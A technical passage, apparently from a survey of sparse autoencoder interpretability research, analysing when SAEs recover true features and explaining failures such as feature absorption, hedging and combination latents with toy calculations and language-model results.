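SAE tests use feature strengths that are never negative. Wang, Wu and Yu (2019) extended the theory to that case in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*. For independent features in orthogonal directions, their condition reduces to every feature firing on less than half of the inputs, which agrees with the tilt calculation. They also proved that if the true vectors are a sharp local minimum, they are the only one, apart from changes of order and sign. A local minimum is sharp if the loss rises in proportion to the distance from it, as $|x|$ does at zero but $x^2$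 does not.

The uniqueness theorem requires strengths that vary continuously, but in the four-feature test every strength is 1. Two active features can then cancel exactly along $g_2$, which is how the diagonals get a lower L1 in the table. A small spread in the strengths, like the 0.2 in the earlier worked sample, satisfies the theorem's condition.

A unique sharp minimum may not be the lowest minimum or the only one. In the example with $p = 0.2$, rotating the pair of directions raises the L1 from 0.40 to 0.512 at about 39 degrees, then lowers it to 0.509 at 45 degrees, so the diagonals are a shallow local minimum. Wang and colleagues give a case where the diagonals have a lower L1 than the true features. Two orthogonal features fire independently on 67% of inputs, with strengths nearly equal in magnitude whenever both fire. The average L1 is about 10.7 for the true features and about 10.6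 for the diagonals.

*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proves that, given on the order of $n \log n$ samples, with high probability no other set of $n$ vectors describes the data as sparsely as the true one. The theorem measures sparsity by counting nonzero coefficients instead of using L1. By this measure, mixing two features makes a description less sparse. If each fires on 20% of inputs, a direction that mixes them is usually nonzero whenever either fires, which is 36% of the time. The theorem requires independent coefficients with symmetric signs and a firing probability between $1/n$ and a fixed constant. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that provably finds the vectors, but it needs more samples and sparser data, with at most roughly $\sqrt{n}$ active features per sample. That guarantee doesn't carry over to an SAE, because the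 algorithm solves a series of linear programs.

The other theorems also don't show that gradient descent will reach the right minimum when an SAE starts from random weights. The evidence for that comes from the training run.

### Do the data single out the experimenter's features?

A more basic worry is that the "true" features may be only the experimenter's way of describing the data. This worry came up in the comments on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo et al., 2024). In that experiment, the inputs had two groups of two features, such as two colours and two shapes, and every input contained one feature from each group. A toy network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, with the colours in opposite directions along one axis and the shapes in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. At almost every learning rate and L1 coefficient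 tried, SAEs trained on the network's activations mostly learned the diagonals, which correspond to combinations such as "red circle".

One commenter argued that this was not a failure, because a plane has infinitely many orthogonal bases and the SAE's training data contain no information about which one the experimenter used. Another replied that the situation was worse, because the data favoured the diagonals.

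The second commenter was right about the first version of the experiment, in which the colour and the shape on each input have the same strength $A$. Every activation then lies on a diagonal, and the L1 norm of the feature activations is $2A$ with the original features but only $\sqrt2 A$ with a diagonal feature. Each input is also one of only four colour-shape combinations, so the combinations are arguably the better features.

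In a second version, the two strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the activations fill a square evenly. The SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly. The L1 penalty explains this result, since it averages 1 with the original axes and 0.94 with the diagonals. The second commenter argued that the diagonals are the directions of greatest variation, but a uniformly filled square has the same variance in every direction.

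The first commenter's objection is too strong for this version. A scatter plot would show a square whose sides reveal the axes. The positions along the two axes are independent and not normally distributed, and classical results in independent component analysis, which Spielman and colleagues cite, imply that the axes can therefore be identified from enough data. The L1 penalty leads to the wrong directions because both axes are in use on every input, which corresponds to $p = 1$ in the earlier calculation.

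The objection does hold if the positions along the axes are independent, normally distributed and never zero. The activations then form a round cloud, so every orthogonal basis gives the same L1 penalty, as Wang and colleagues point out.

Independence can make the true features detectable in the data, and sparsity lets an L1 penalty find them. The features in the four-feature test are both independent and sparse, and nearly nine in ten of the nonzero activations lie exactly along a true feature. Rotated features would have to fire in a coordinated way to produce the same data.

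Anders and colleagues also made the features sparser, so that 75% of inputs contained a single colour or a single shape. More of the SAEs found the original features, but some still learned combinations. The L1 penalty can't easily explain those failures, because if the network kept the same layout, the penalty would average about 0.63 for the original features and 0.77 for the diagonals. Training may have stopped at a poor solution. Demian Till, whose earlier post had prompted the experiment, noticed a similar problem in the first version, where few runs came close to the minimum of their own loss. Till suspected that SAEs with so few parameters get stuck in local minima, and Anders replied that in preliminary results, larger ones seemed to get stuck less.

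## When one feature fires only with another

Many concepts imply others, as "dog" implies "animal" and a token that spells "short" must start with S. Features for such concepts form a hierarchy, in which the child feature fires only when the parent feature does. Chanin and colleagues added a hierarchy to the four-feature test by letting feature 1, the child, fire only when feature 0, the parent, fires. They kept the directions orthogonal and the firing rates at 25% for the parent and 5% for each of the other features. The SAE still reconstructed its inputs, but it no longer had one latent for each feature.

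### What the SAE learns

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives the trained SAE's responses to three inputs. Each latent is labelled here by the feature it mainly tracks.

| Active features, at strength 1 | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Feature 2's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 0 | 1.42 | 0 |
| Feature 2 only | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

When the parent and child features fire together, the parent's latent is off and the child's latent reconstructs both features. The child latent's decoder column points along $f_0 + f_1$. Because the features are perpendicular unit vectors, their sum has length $\sqrt2$. The decoder column has length 1, so the latent needs an activation of about 1.41 to reproduce the sum.

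The parent's latent keeps the correct decoder direction, $f_0$, but its encoder row becomes $f_0 - f_1$. When both features fire, their contributions cancel, so the latent fires only when the parent fires without the child. Chanin and colleagues called this failure "feature absorption" because the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction. The latents for features 2 and 3, which still fire independently, remain correct.

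The problem would be hard to see in several of the usual scores. Explained variance is close to 1, and the MCC is 0.93, because the child's latent still has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its own feature. The parent's latent has a perfect decoder direction and a precision of 1, but its recall is only 0.8, because it misses the fifth of the parent's appearances that include the child. Someone who looked only at inputs where this latent fires would find the parent in every one and conclude that the latent tracks the parent.

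### Why absorption lowers the loss

The true features and the absorbed version both reconstruct every input exactly, so the sparsity penalty decides between them.

| Active features | Probability | L1, true features | L1, absorbed | Active latents, true features | Active latents, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.05 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |
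| Average | | 0.30 | 0.271 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Absorption is sparser by either measure and costs nothing in reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues' proof uses the family of SAEs from the tilt calculation above, in which the child's decoder column is $f_1 + \delta f_0$ and the parent's encoder row is $f_0 - \delta f_1$. For independent features, the tilt $\delta$ caused an error whenever the second feature fired alone. In a hierarchy the child never fires alone, so every SAE in the family reconstructs perfectly. When both features fire, the parent's latent has the value $1 - \delta$ and the child's has the value 1. The expected L1 is therefore

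$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta),$$

where $p_{10}$ is the probability that the parent fires alone and $p_{11}$ the probability that both fire. Any increase in $\delta$ lowers it, until absorption is complete at $\delta = 1$.

With these firing rates, the L1 in the proof falls from 0.30 to 0.25, because the proof lets the child's decoder column grow to length $\sqrt2$ without a penalty. If the columns must have length 1, the L1 falls only to 0.271. On inputs with both features, it is then $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which keeps falling until $\delta = 1$.

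The proof compares only the SAEs in this family, but a simple bound shows that no other SAE can do better for these two features. With decoder columns of length 1 and no decoder bias, the latents' values must add up to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct. That length is 1 for the parent alone and $\sqrt2$ for the pair, and absorption achieves both values.

Merging the two features doesn't lower the loss when they are independent and the SAE has one latent per feature. At the same firing rates, both features would fire on 1.25% of inputs and the child alone on 3.75%. When the child fires alone, the closest approximation along the merged direction is $\tfrac12(f_0 + f_1)$, which has a squared error of 0.5. The parent's latent can't subtract the unwanted half of $f_0$ because latents are never negative. On average, merging would add about 0.019 to the squared error and remove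 about 0.018 from the L1. The loss multiplies the L1 by only 0.00003, so the added error would raise the loss by more than 30,000 times as much as the smaller L1 would lower it. Merging can still lower the loss if the SAE has spare latents, and *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, found a merged latent in an SAE with eight latents for four independent features.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give another explanation in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, based on reconstruction error alone. They prove that if an SAE can have a latent that responds to all of a parent's sub-concepts, it can also have one that responds to all but one of them, with a separate latent for the exception. They connect such arrangements to partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the loss, so training can get stuck. Their result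 on partial minima also covers many other ways of grouping features, so it helps explain how absorption could persist, but the L1 argument is still needed to explain why training would favour it.

Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty either. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE, limited to an average of two active latents, on 12 orthogonal features. Ten of them fired independently on 15% of inputs each. The other two were a parent, which fired on 40% of inputs, and a child, which fired on 60% of the inputs that contained the parent. The true L0 was therefore 2.14, slightly above the SAE's limit. The SAE learned absorption, which needs only 1.90 active latents on average. The experiment doesn't show whether a BatchTopK SAE would do the same with a limit comfortably above the true L0.

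### Looser relationships

So far the parent has always fired at strength 1. A merged latent adds parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it can't reproduce inputs on which the parent's strength varies. Chanin and colleagues gave the parent a magnitude spread of 0.1 and got these responses:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
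| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent now supplies a fixed amount of the parent's direction, about 0.78, and the parent's latent supplies the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1 and 0.12 when it is 0.9. At 0.75, the child's latent already supplies slightly too much, so the parent's latent turns off. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. Both latents usually fire, so the average number of active latents hardly falls, but in the second row the L1 is 1.49 instead of the 2 that separate latents would need. A test that checks only whether the parent's latent fires would miss most of the absorption. The value of the parent's latent is also misleading, since it drops from 1.00 to 0.22 when the child appears, although the parent is just as strong.

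The hierarchy doesn't have to be strict. In another experiment in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, 95% of the child's appearances were with the parent and 5% were without it. The post compares two L1 coefficients:

| Active features | Parent's latent, 0.005 | Child's latent, 0.005 | Parent's latent, 0.02 | Child's latent, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1.00 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
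| Both | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Child only | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.70 |

At the lower coefficient, the child's latent absorbs about 0.4 of the parent's direction, and both latents still fire when they should. At the higher coefficient, absorption is complete. The SAE then reconstructs the child alone as half parent and half child, but the child appears alone so rarely that the sparsity gain outweighs the error.

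The tilt formula for $\delta$ predicts this direction of change, because $\delta$ grows with the L1 coefficient and with the ratio of joint appearances to solo ones, which is 19 to 1 here. But it badly underestimates the size of the change, giving a tilt of about 0.05 at the lower coefficient. The post also lists 0.00003 as the default coefficient but then treats 0.005 as the starting point, so the exact coefficient at which absorption becomes complete is not very reliable.

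At the higher coefficient, the encoder row of the child's latent also responded to the parent, which the post calls strange and leaves unexplained. Adding the parent to an input that contains the child raises the latent from 0.70 to 1.40. The encoder is linear before the ReLU, so its row must contribute 0.70 for the parent. A bias of −0.70 or lower then keeps the latent off when the parent fires alone. Responding to the parent is useful because the best value for the child alone is 0.71, and a value of 1.41 would double the squared error on those inputs from 0.5 to 1.

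In the post, the same absorption pattern appeared with overlapping features, and tying the encoder to the decoder prevented it in these small tests.

### First letters in a language model

Chanin and colleagues had first noticed absorption in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts containing examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", ending with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply, and ran the SAEs on the activation at that word. Spelling is convenient for this test because every token's first letter is known. They trained a linear probe on the activations to estimate each letter's direction, then picked the latent for each letter whose encoder row was closest to the probe.

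In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", although the S probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

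To check that the model used the S component of latent 1085, the "short" latent, the researchers set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average of the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. The S component was therefore carrying the spelling information, as the parent component does in the child's decoder column in the four-feature test.

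The Gemma results alone couldn't show what causes absorption. Latent 6510 might have missed "short" because the model's features overlap, or because the model represents spelling in a nonlinear way that no single direction captures. The four-feature test excludes both explanations by construction, and absorption still occurs, so a hierarchy and pressure towards sparsity are enough to cause it without superposition or nonlinear features.

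Chanin and colleagues next measured how common absorption is. They had to distinguish it from feature splitting, in which several latents divide a concept into interpretable parts, such as one latent for capital L and another for lower-case l. Their metric first groups such latents together. It then counts a token as a case of absorption if the probe identifies the letter correctly, none of the grouped latents fires, and one other latent both points slightly along the probe direction and has by far the largest effect when removed. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it.

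This count is probably too low, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The metric also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by later layers the model has moved the spelling information to another token. The benchmark suite *SAEBench* uses an extended version that covers partial and shared absorption and works at every layer.

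More recent measurements complicate the comparison with a parent and child. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, repeated the first-letter task on 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Of the tokens that the probe classified correctly, they counted 22–32% as absorbed in TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 40, but at most 2.4% in TopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 or more. A high L0 brought a different problem, however. At an L0 of 640, the main latent for a typical letter fired on at least half the tokens of about nine letters.

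The same study found that the absorbing latents often don't represent children of the letter feature. In one SAE, the main S latent missed 682 test tokens that start with S, and one other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent responds to "st" anywhere in a token, including "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. Even in the looser toy hierarchy, the child appeared with its parent 95% of the time, so the toy argument is a much weaker reason to expect absorption here.

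The study also reports that none of its 7,067 absorbing latents fires mostly on tokens where the letter's main latent fires, and presents this as evidence against a parent-child relationship. This is weak evidence because absorption would produce the same result even in a perfect hierarchy. In the four-feature test, the child's latent fires only when the parent's latent is off. The 56% figure is more informative because it compares the latent with the spelling of the tokens.

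In the four-feature test, the parent's latent turns off because the encoder row cancels the parent's signal. In TopK SAEs, it may also turn off for a different reason. In the TopK SAEs with an L0 of 20, the letter's latent still had a positive value before selection on 85–96% of the tokens where only a more specific latent fired. It was off on these tokens because 20 other latents had larger values.

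## When the SAE has too many or too few latents

In most of the tests so far, the SAE had one latent per feature, which nobody can arrange for a language model. Even when the features are orthogonal and independent, SAEs can recover them at one width and fail to at another.

### Spare latents

The test in *Broken Latents* uses four orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, each firing independently on 20% of inputs at strength 1. The SAE has eight latents, and its encoder and decoder can differ. Ideally, four latents would learn the features and the other four would stop firing. In the trained SAE, only two stopped firing. Two others learned the same feature, and one learned the sum of features 0 and 1, even though each of those features also had its own latent.

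The combination latent lowers the L1 penalty. If $z_0$ and $z_1$ are the strengths of the two features, one way to build it is

$$h_0 = \text{ReLU}(z_0 - z_1), \quad h_1 = \text{ReLU}(z_1 - z_0), \quad h_{01} = \sqrt2\,\text{ReLU}(z_0 + z_1 - 1),$$

where the third latent's decoder column points along $f_0 + f_1$. When feature 0 fires alone, only $h_0$ is active. When both fire, only $h_{01}$ is active, with the value $\sqrt2$. The reconstruction is exact in every case, but the L1 on inputs with both features is 1.41 instead of 2. Both fire on 4% of inputs, so the average L1 falls by 0.023 from a total of 0.80. That is only 3%, but it costs nothing in reconstruction, so any positive L1 coefficient favours it. The duplicate latent neither helps nor hurts, since two latents with the same direction can divide the feature's strength between them without changing the sum.

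More latents would allow a lower L1. With a latent for each of the 15 possible combinations of the four features, the average L1 would be 0.67. Doing the same for twenty features would take more than a million latents. The trained SAE didn't use all its latents, perhaps because a latent that has stopped firing receives no gradient from reconstruction or L1, so training can't easily repurpose it.

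Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, predicted combination latents before anyone tested for them. In Till's example, an SAE has three latents and the data has three features, of which features 1 and 2 are common and feature 3 is rare. The SAE could use one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone, and one for the two together, leaving no latent for feature 3.

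How rare would feature 3 have to be? Suppose it fires with probability $r$, features 1 and 2 fire together with probability $q$, and every strength is 1. Giving the third latent to feature 3 removes a squared error of about $r$ and adds $\lambda r$ to the loss. Giving it to the combination saves $0.59\lambda q$. Ignoring shrinkage and the decoder bias, the combination wins if

$$r(1 - \lambda) < 0.59\,\lambda q.$$

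Feature 3 would have to be about 15 times rarer than the pair at an L1 coefficient of 0.1, and about 57,000 times rarer at 0.00003, the coefficient in the original four-feature test. So with a weak penalty, the SAE mostly uses spare latents to represent combinations.

Till also argued that widening the SAE might not help. If the strengths of features 1 and 2 vary, one combination latent can't match every ratio between them, so an SAE could use extra latents for further mixtures of the same two features. Till used this argument to reinterpret a result in *Towards Monosemanticity*. An SAE with 512 latents had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose, while an SAE with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Bricken and colleagues suggested that wider SAEs were approaching the model's true features, which might be finer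 still. Till's alternative was that the true features might be "the" and the various subjects, and that the wider SAE had latents for more of their combinations. The eight-latent experiment shows that an SAE can learn such combinations, but it doesn't show what the language model represents.

As a remedy, Till proposed penalising the cosine similarity between decoder directions, since a combination latent has a similarity of 0.71 with the latent for each of its parts. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tried two versions of this penalty on its colour-and-shape data, and neither helped. In the version without absolute values, the SAEs found the same diagonals as before. In the version with absolute values, some latents collapsed onto the same direction and stayed there, because moving one to a useful direction would first have raised the penalty. This wasn't a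 good test of the remedy for spare latents, because the SAE had only four latents and its diagonals were already perpendicular or opposite to one another.

Language models probably have more features than any SAE has latents, so spare latents may seem an unlikely problem. *Broken Latents* suggests that they could occur in SAEs for small models, such as ones that play board games. They also matter for reporting the simplest test. "An SAE recovers independent orthogonal features" is true of an L1 SAE with one latent per feature and sparse enough firing, and the same SAE with twice as many latents can fail. (A tied SAE with eight latents learned the four features and let the rest die.)

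### Too few latents

An SAE with fewer latents than features has to leave some features out, and it can do so cleanly if the features are independent. *Broken Latents* describes a test of an SAE with five latents on 20 orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. From the first feature to the last, firing probability rose steadily to 0.3 while strength fell from 20 to 1, so the rarest features were the strongest.

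Leaving out a feature of strength $m$ that fires with probability $p$ adds an average squared error of $pm^2$. The post therefore predicted that the SAE would learn the five features with the largest $pm^2$, which were features 4 to 8, in the middle of the range. The SAE learned exactly those, with no trace of the other 15 in its latents. The decoder bias can always add a feature's average contribution, which reduces the error from leaving it out to $p(1-p)m^2$, so giving a latent to a feature that is nearly always on reduces the error less.

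This clean selection depends on the features being independent. When the experimenters made feature 12 fire whenever feature 5 or feature 7 did, a tied SAE's latents for features 5 and 7 each picked up part of feature 12's direction. This happened because feature 12 fires with those features and wasn't among the five that the SAE had room for.

### One latent for two features

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the smallest version of the problem by training an SAE with a single latent on two orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. Both features had strength 1, and feature 1 fired on 25% of inputs. The experiments differed only in how often feature 2 fired with feature 1 and without it.

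| Relationship | Feature 2's rate with feature 1 | Feature 2's rate without feature 1 | Feature 2 in the latent | Does a higher L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.20 | None | Not needed |
| Hierarchical | 0.20 | 0 | Positive | No |
| Positively correlated | 0.20 | 0.10 | Positive | Yes, if high enough |
| Anti-correlated | 0.10 | 0.20 | Negative | No |

Chanin and colleagues call the mixing in the last three rows "feature hedging". The latent mainly tracks feature 1, but it also contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own.

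With independent features the latent was clean, but the decoder bias wasn't. It should have been zero, since the data had no constant part. Instead it contained feature 2 with a strength of 0.2, the same as feature 2's firing probability. If the bias always adds $b$ of feature 2, the average squared error along that direction is

$$0.2(1-b)^2 + 0.8\,b^2,$$

which is smallest at $b = 0.2$. The error is then 0.16, compared with 0.20 for no bias. The SAE accepts a small error on the 80% of inputs without feature 2 in return for a smaller one on the other 20%.

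This flaw in the bias also keeps the latent from mixing features. Without a decoder bias, a latent along $f_1$ would leave an error of 0.20, and one along $f_1 + 0.62 f_2$ would leave only 0.17, so the latent would mix the two features even though they are independent. With the bias at 0.2, mixing doesn't reduce the error, by the same argument that ruled out tilted latents in the four-feature test.

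That protection disappears when the features are correlated. If the correlation is positive, a constant bias adds too little of feature 2 on inputs with feature 1, so the latent adds more of it. If the correlation is negative, the bias adds too much, so the latent subtracts some.

The L1 penalty helps prevent hedging in only one of these cases. If feature 2 can fire alone, a positive component of it in the encoder can make the latent fire on extra inputs, which increases the L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues found hedging with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and none with 0.1. In a hierarchy, feature 2 never fires alone, so a positive component doesn't make the latent fire on extra inputs. A negative component doesn't make the latent fire more often either.

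This explanation fits the encoder better than the decoder. Adding a little of feature 2 to the decoder column wouldn't make the latent fire on more inputs, and by the same arithmetic it would still lower the squared error by about 0.002. A penalty that removes hedging from the encoder could therefore leave a slight amount in the decoder.

Chanin and colleagues also trained two-latent SAEs on the positively correlated and anti-correlated data, keeping the L1 coefficient at 0.001. Both SAEs recovered the two features perfectly, so moderate correlation is harmless in this test if every feature has a latent. A shortage of latents is also harmless if the features are independent and one is clearly the better one for the latent to represent, so the damage requires both correlation and a shortage of latents.

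Correlation may matter less when an SAE faces other problems too. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength of random correlations between features from 0 to 0.25, with L0 fixed at 25. This had a smaller effect than varying superposition. They think interference and hierarchy probably overshadowed the effect of correlation.

### Why squared error rewards mixing

The hierarchical case is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose feature 1 fires alone on 30% of inputs and with feature 2 on 10%, and nothing fires on the rest. The SAE is tied, has no biases, and has one latent, whose direction makes an angle $\theta$ with $f_1$ and $90° - \theta$ with $f_2$. The latent's value is the dot product of its direction with the input, so the reconstruction is the closest point to the input along that direction. The squared errors are

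- $\sin^2\theta$ if feature 1 fires alone
- $2 - (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 = 1 - \sin 2\theta$ if both fire.

The average error is therefore

$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\tan 2\theta = 2 \times 0.1/0.3$, so $\theta$ is 16.8 degrees and the best direction is about $f_1 + 0.30 f_2$.

| Latent's direction | Error, feature 1 alone | Error, both | Average error |
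|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| $f_1 + 0.30 f_2$ | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.070 |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.150 |

Tilting the latent away from $f_1$ by a small angle adds an error proportional to the square of the angle when feature 1 fires alone, but removes an error proportional to the angle when both features fire. For a small enough angle, the tilt removes more error than it adds, so the correct direction is best only if the two features never fire together.

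In general, $\tan 2\theta$ is twice the probability that both features fire divided by the probability that feature 1 fires alone. For the single-latent hierarchy in the earlier table, the formula gives $f_1 + 0.24 f_2$, and the trained SAE had an $f_2$ component of about a quarter. Swapping the probabilities in the worked example, so that the features fire together on 30% of inputs and feature 1 fires alone on 10%, changes the best direction to $f_1 + 0.85 f_2$, close to an even mixture.

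The sparsity penalty contributes almost nothing to this effect. Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss with L1 coefficients of 0 and 0.1, and the minimum stayed in essentially the same place. In the worked example, a coefficient of 0.1 shifts the best angle by less than 0.2 degrees.

Unlike hedging, absorption comes from pressure towards sparsity in an SAE that can already reconstruct everything. Absorption puts a negative component of the child feature into only the encoder of the parent's latent, while hedging puts a positive component into both the encoder and the decoder. Narrowing an SAE reduces absorption but increases hedging, which is a problem for Matryoshka SAEs because they train narrow SAEs inside a wide one.

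An earlier post by the same team, also called *Feature Hedging*, tested the explanation by changing the loss. Training started with squared error, then switched to the unsquared length of the error vector, which penalises one large error less, relative to several small ones. The single-latent SAEs then learned feature 1 correctly in the hierarchical, correlated and anti-correlated cases, and the decoder bias went to zero. This is good evidence that squaring the error causes hedging in these small tests.

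The new loss, which the post calls snap loss, worked less well in other tests. In a test with 20 features and five latents, it gave much cleaner latents when the 15 features without a latent fired on about 10% of inputs, but not when the rate rose to 15%. It also failed for a parent feature that always fired with at least one of its 14 child features. On Gemma-2-2B, snap loss made no clear difference to reconstruction or to the *SAEBench* scores. The post concludes that hedging in real SAEs is either very large or too small to notice, but acknowledges that snap loss may not be useful there.

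### Looking for hedging in language models

We don't know the true features behind a real SAE, so we can't identify hedging directly from its weights. Chanin and colleagues looked for a side effect. If a latent contains part of a missing feature, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part, so the old latent's decoder direction should change along the new latent's direction.

Their measure, hedging degree, starts with a trained SAE of $L$ latents. They add 64 new latents and continue training, and they also train the original SAE on the same extra text without adding any. For each old latent $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between its decoder directions in the two SAEs. Then

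$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \Big( \|P_{\text{new}}\Delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\Delta_i\| \Big),$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the space spanned by the new latents, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ does the same for 64 random directions. They used the decoder because absorption should change only the encoder of an existing parent latent.

Among SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging degree was far higher in the narrow ones, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but didn't reach zero in any SAE. BatchTopK SAEs had a higher hedging degree than L1 SAEs, which fits the finding that an L1 penalty can remove some positive hedging. A very low L0 also seemed to increase hedging degree in BatchTopK SAEs, but much less than narrowness did.

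Part of the decline with width may come from the formula, which averages over all the old latents even though the number of new ones is always 64. There is one new latent for every two old ones at a width of 128, and one for every 1,024 at a width of 65,536. If each new feature had leaked into only a few old latents, the average would fall as the SAE grew, even if those few were just as badly mixed. The value also depends on how many latents the experimenter adds, so it doesn't measure what fraction of a typical latent is contamination.

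A measurement in the earlier post avoids the averaging problem. An SAE on Gemma-2-2B started with 64 latents and grew by 64 at a time to 512, and the post measured what share of the change in the old latents lay in the space of the new ones. The share was 40–50%, compared with about 2% for 64 random directions, and it fell as the SAE grew, though the experiment covered only very narrow SAEs. Hedging predicts this result, but the test doesn't rule out other ways new latents could take over work from old ones.

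In one example from the paper, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. The "rel" latent looks like the parent and the new latent like its child, since "rel" can also introduce other kinds of link.

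The decoder bias is a less useful sign. If it collects features that have no latent, it should shrink as the SAE gets wider. On Gemma-2-2B, it shrank up to a width of roughly 2,000 to 4,000, then grew. In the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have between about 16,000 and a million latents, it tended to shrink with width but also varied with L0. The earlier post tentatively explains the growth but not the link with L0.

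### Combining two features

Hedging and combination latents both change what an SAE does when two features appear together. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this by presenting two known features, first separately and then together, and recording which latents fired each time. If the SAE represents the features separately, the latents that fire for the pair should be the ones that fired for either feature alone. They call this union consistency. Recall is the share of the expected latents that fire, and precision is the share of the firing latents that were expected.

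The smallest tests used 10, 50 or 100 nearly orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space, each firing independently on 20% of inputs. The L1 SAEs had between 8 and 100 latents. Scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1. The clearest failures were in the 10-feature tests, where narrow SAEs kept precision near 1 but had lower recall. Some latents fired when a feature was active alone but not when a second feature was also active.

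Bolik and colleagues suggest that this may be a kind of hedging. That label is doubtful because hedging in the strict sense requires correlated features, and these were independent. The features were also equally common and equally strong, so squared error did not favor any of them, unlike in the test with 20 features and five latents.

In a 1,000-dimensional version with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 features, scores were poor when the SAE had far fewer latents than features, and they rose sharply as the two numbers became comparable. When there were 5,000 features, scores were already high with somewhat fewer latents. In a third version, which took its directions from a Gemma Scope SAE, scores were worst at around 200 latents and could be high again in much narrower SAEs. Bolik and colleagues warn that very narrow SAEs may score well because many inputs activate the same few latents.

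High union consistency is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features. An SAE in which every latent fired on every input would get a perfect score. A high average can also hide combination latents. In the eight-latent SAE described earlier, features 0 and 1 together activate a latent that neither activates alone, so that pair scores zero. If the other five pairs score 1, the average is still 0.83. Another problem with the larger tests is that the SAEs were trained on activations containing hundreds of features at once (about 1,000 when there were 5,000 features) but tested on inputs containing only one or two.

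Each result averages three training runs from different random starting points. Since the score compares an SAE only with itself, similar scores across runs wouldn't show that the SAEs had learned the same latents. Song and colleagues' comparisons between runs, described earlier, test that more directly.

Bolik and colleagues then tried a similar test on language models, including Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They compared the latents that fired on a noun such as "shovel" with those that fired on the same noun after an adjective, as in "yellow shovel". If features simply added up, the adjective would add latents and remove none. But between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents typically stopped firing, and the share rose with more adjectives.

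This is a much larger failure than in most of the artificial tests, but the SAE may not be the cause. In artificial activations, a second feature can be added without changing the first, but a language model may process "shovel" differently when it follows "yellow". In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, roughly 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may have used some of those features and then dropped them. Absorption could also explain some of the loss, but Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed broadly the same pattern as the others.

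## When the SAE is told to be too sparse or not sparse enough

Researchers have usually treated an SAE's L0 as a trade-off, because a lower L0 gives a shorter description of each activation but a larger reconstruction error. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that there is a correct value, the true L0, and that an SAE with a different L0 learns wrong directions even if it has one latent per feature.

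### Slightly too few active latents

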